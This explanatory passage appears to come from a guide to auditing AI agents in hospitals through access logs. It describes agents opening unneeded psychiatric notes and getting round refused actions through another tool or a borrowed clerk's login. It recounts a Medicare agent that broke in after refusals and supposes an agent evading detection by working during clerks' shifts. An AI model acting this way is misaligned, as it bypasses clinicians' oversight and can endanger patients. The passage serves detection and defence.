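Scopes can be too coarse to exclude psychiatric notes, so when an agent opens one, the log may show an ordinary successful read. To find such reads, an auditor can compare the data the agent opened in each chart review with a list of the data the task needs. The auditor has to use the log because the agent's answer often shows no trace of unneeded reads. The auditor can also compare similar tasks. If an agent used the same eight kinds of data in 95 of 100 hip reviews and also opened psychiatric notes in the other five, the auditor would start with those five.

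An unusual read may be justified, perhaps because a letter mentioned a drug that affects bleeding. A clinician should therefore judge whether the reads in a random sample of reviews were needed. If one review in 20 contained an unneeded read, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one such review.

Refusals are easier to count. A single refused schedule change may mean only that the agent misunderstood a request. Forty refusals in ten minutes suggest that it is stuck in a loop or looking for a way around the rule. The most urgent pattern is a series of refusals followed by a success through a different tool or account. The Medicare agent also received refusals before it broke in. If the portal logged them, nobody seems to have acted on them for almost three months.

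Many refusals can also mean that the rule is wrong. If a gate rejects every request for a repeat kidney test, the auditor should check whether someone left that test off the approved list.

To reveal approvals that were too fast for the clinician to have read the draft, an access log must record when the clinician opened each draft and when they signed it. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, a 120-word draft takes about 30 seconds to read, without opening the evidence. A surgeon who signed 40 such drafts in two minutes would have spent an average of three seconds on each.

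Approving 40 tests quickly is a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove carelessness, because the surgeon may have decided on all of them in clinic that morning. Slow approval is weak evidence of careful review, since the draft may have stayed open while the surgeon answered the phone. The auditor should also look at how often the surgeon edits or rejects drafts and, ideally, how many planted errors the surgeon catches. Routine blood tests and orders to stop an anticoagulant need separate thresholds.

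**Changes made by another route.** A change that the agent made through a clerk's account won't appear in the agent's log, so the auditor has to start from the theatre system's history and explain every change in it. Suppose the history lists 140 changes in a week. Booking staff made 131 during their shifts, and six match requests that the agent filed and a clerk accepted. The auditor needs to investigate the remaining three.

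One of the three might be a change from a clerk's account at 3 a.m., when the clerk was at home. Other signs of a borrowed login are an account that is active in two places at once or opens a dozen charts in ten seconds. An agent that works slowly during the clerk's shift would be much harder to find, which is another reason to prevent staff from lending logins rather than rely on auditors to notice afterwards.

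### What the logs leave unknown

Even a complete log contains only what the hospital's systems can detect. The Ontario tool did not need a patient's chart. If a clinician copies the hip patient's history into an unapproved chatbot, the EHR may record that the clinician opened her chart but not where the text went.

A log can show that an agent retrieved the patient's kidney result, but not that it interpreted the result correctly. An auditor has to compare the agent's note with the chart to check the interpretation. Many systems can also store the agent's explanation of its actions, which may help to reconstruct an error. But the same model generates that explanation, so it is weak evidence of what caused the action.

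Missing actions are also hard to find. If the agent never looked up the kidney result, the log will contain no entry recording the omission. An auditor can find it only by knowing that the task required the result and searching for reviews in which the agent didn't look it up. An ordinary log may also not show that an administrator has deleted entries, a problem that tamper-evident ledgers address.

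The logs contain private information. An entry showing that an agent searched for a patient's HIV result reveals something about the patient even if it leaves out the result. Hospitals therefore need to limit who can read the logs and should record a reference to the chart data instead of copying the data into each entry.

An audit can prevent harm only if it is done early enough. A monthly review might not discover that someone moved the hip replacement without approval until after the patient had arrived for surgery with apixaban in her blood. A hospital should check for unexplained changes to the next few days' operations at least daily. If it finds any, it should phone the pre-operative clinic before the patient takes her next tablet.
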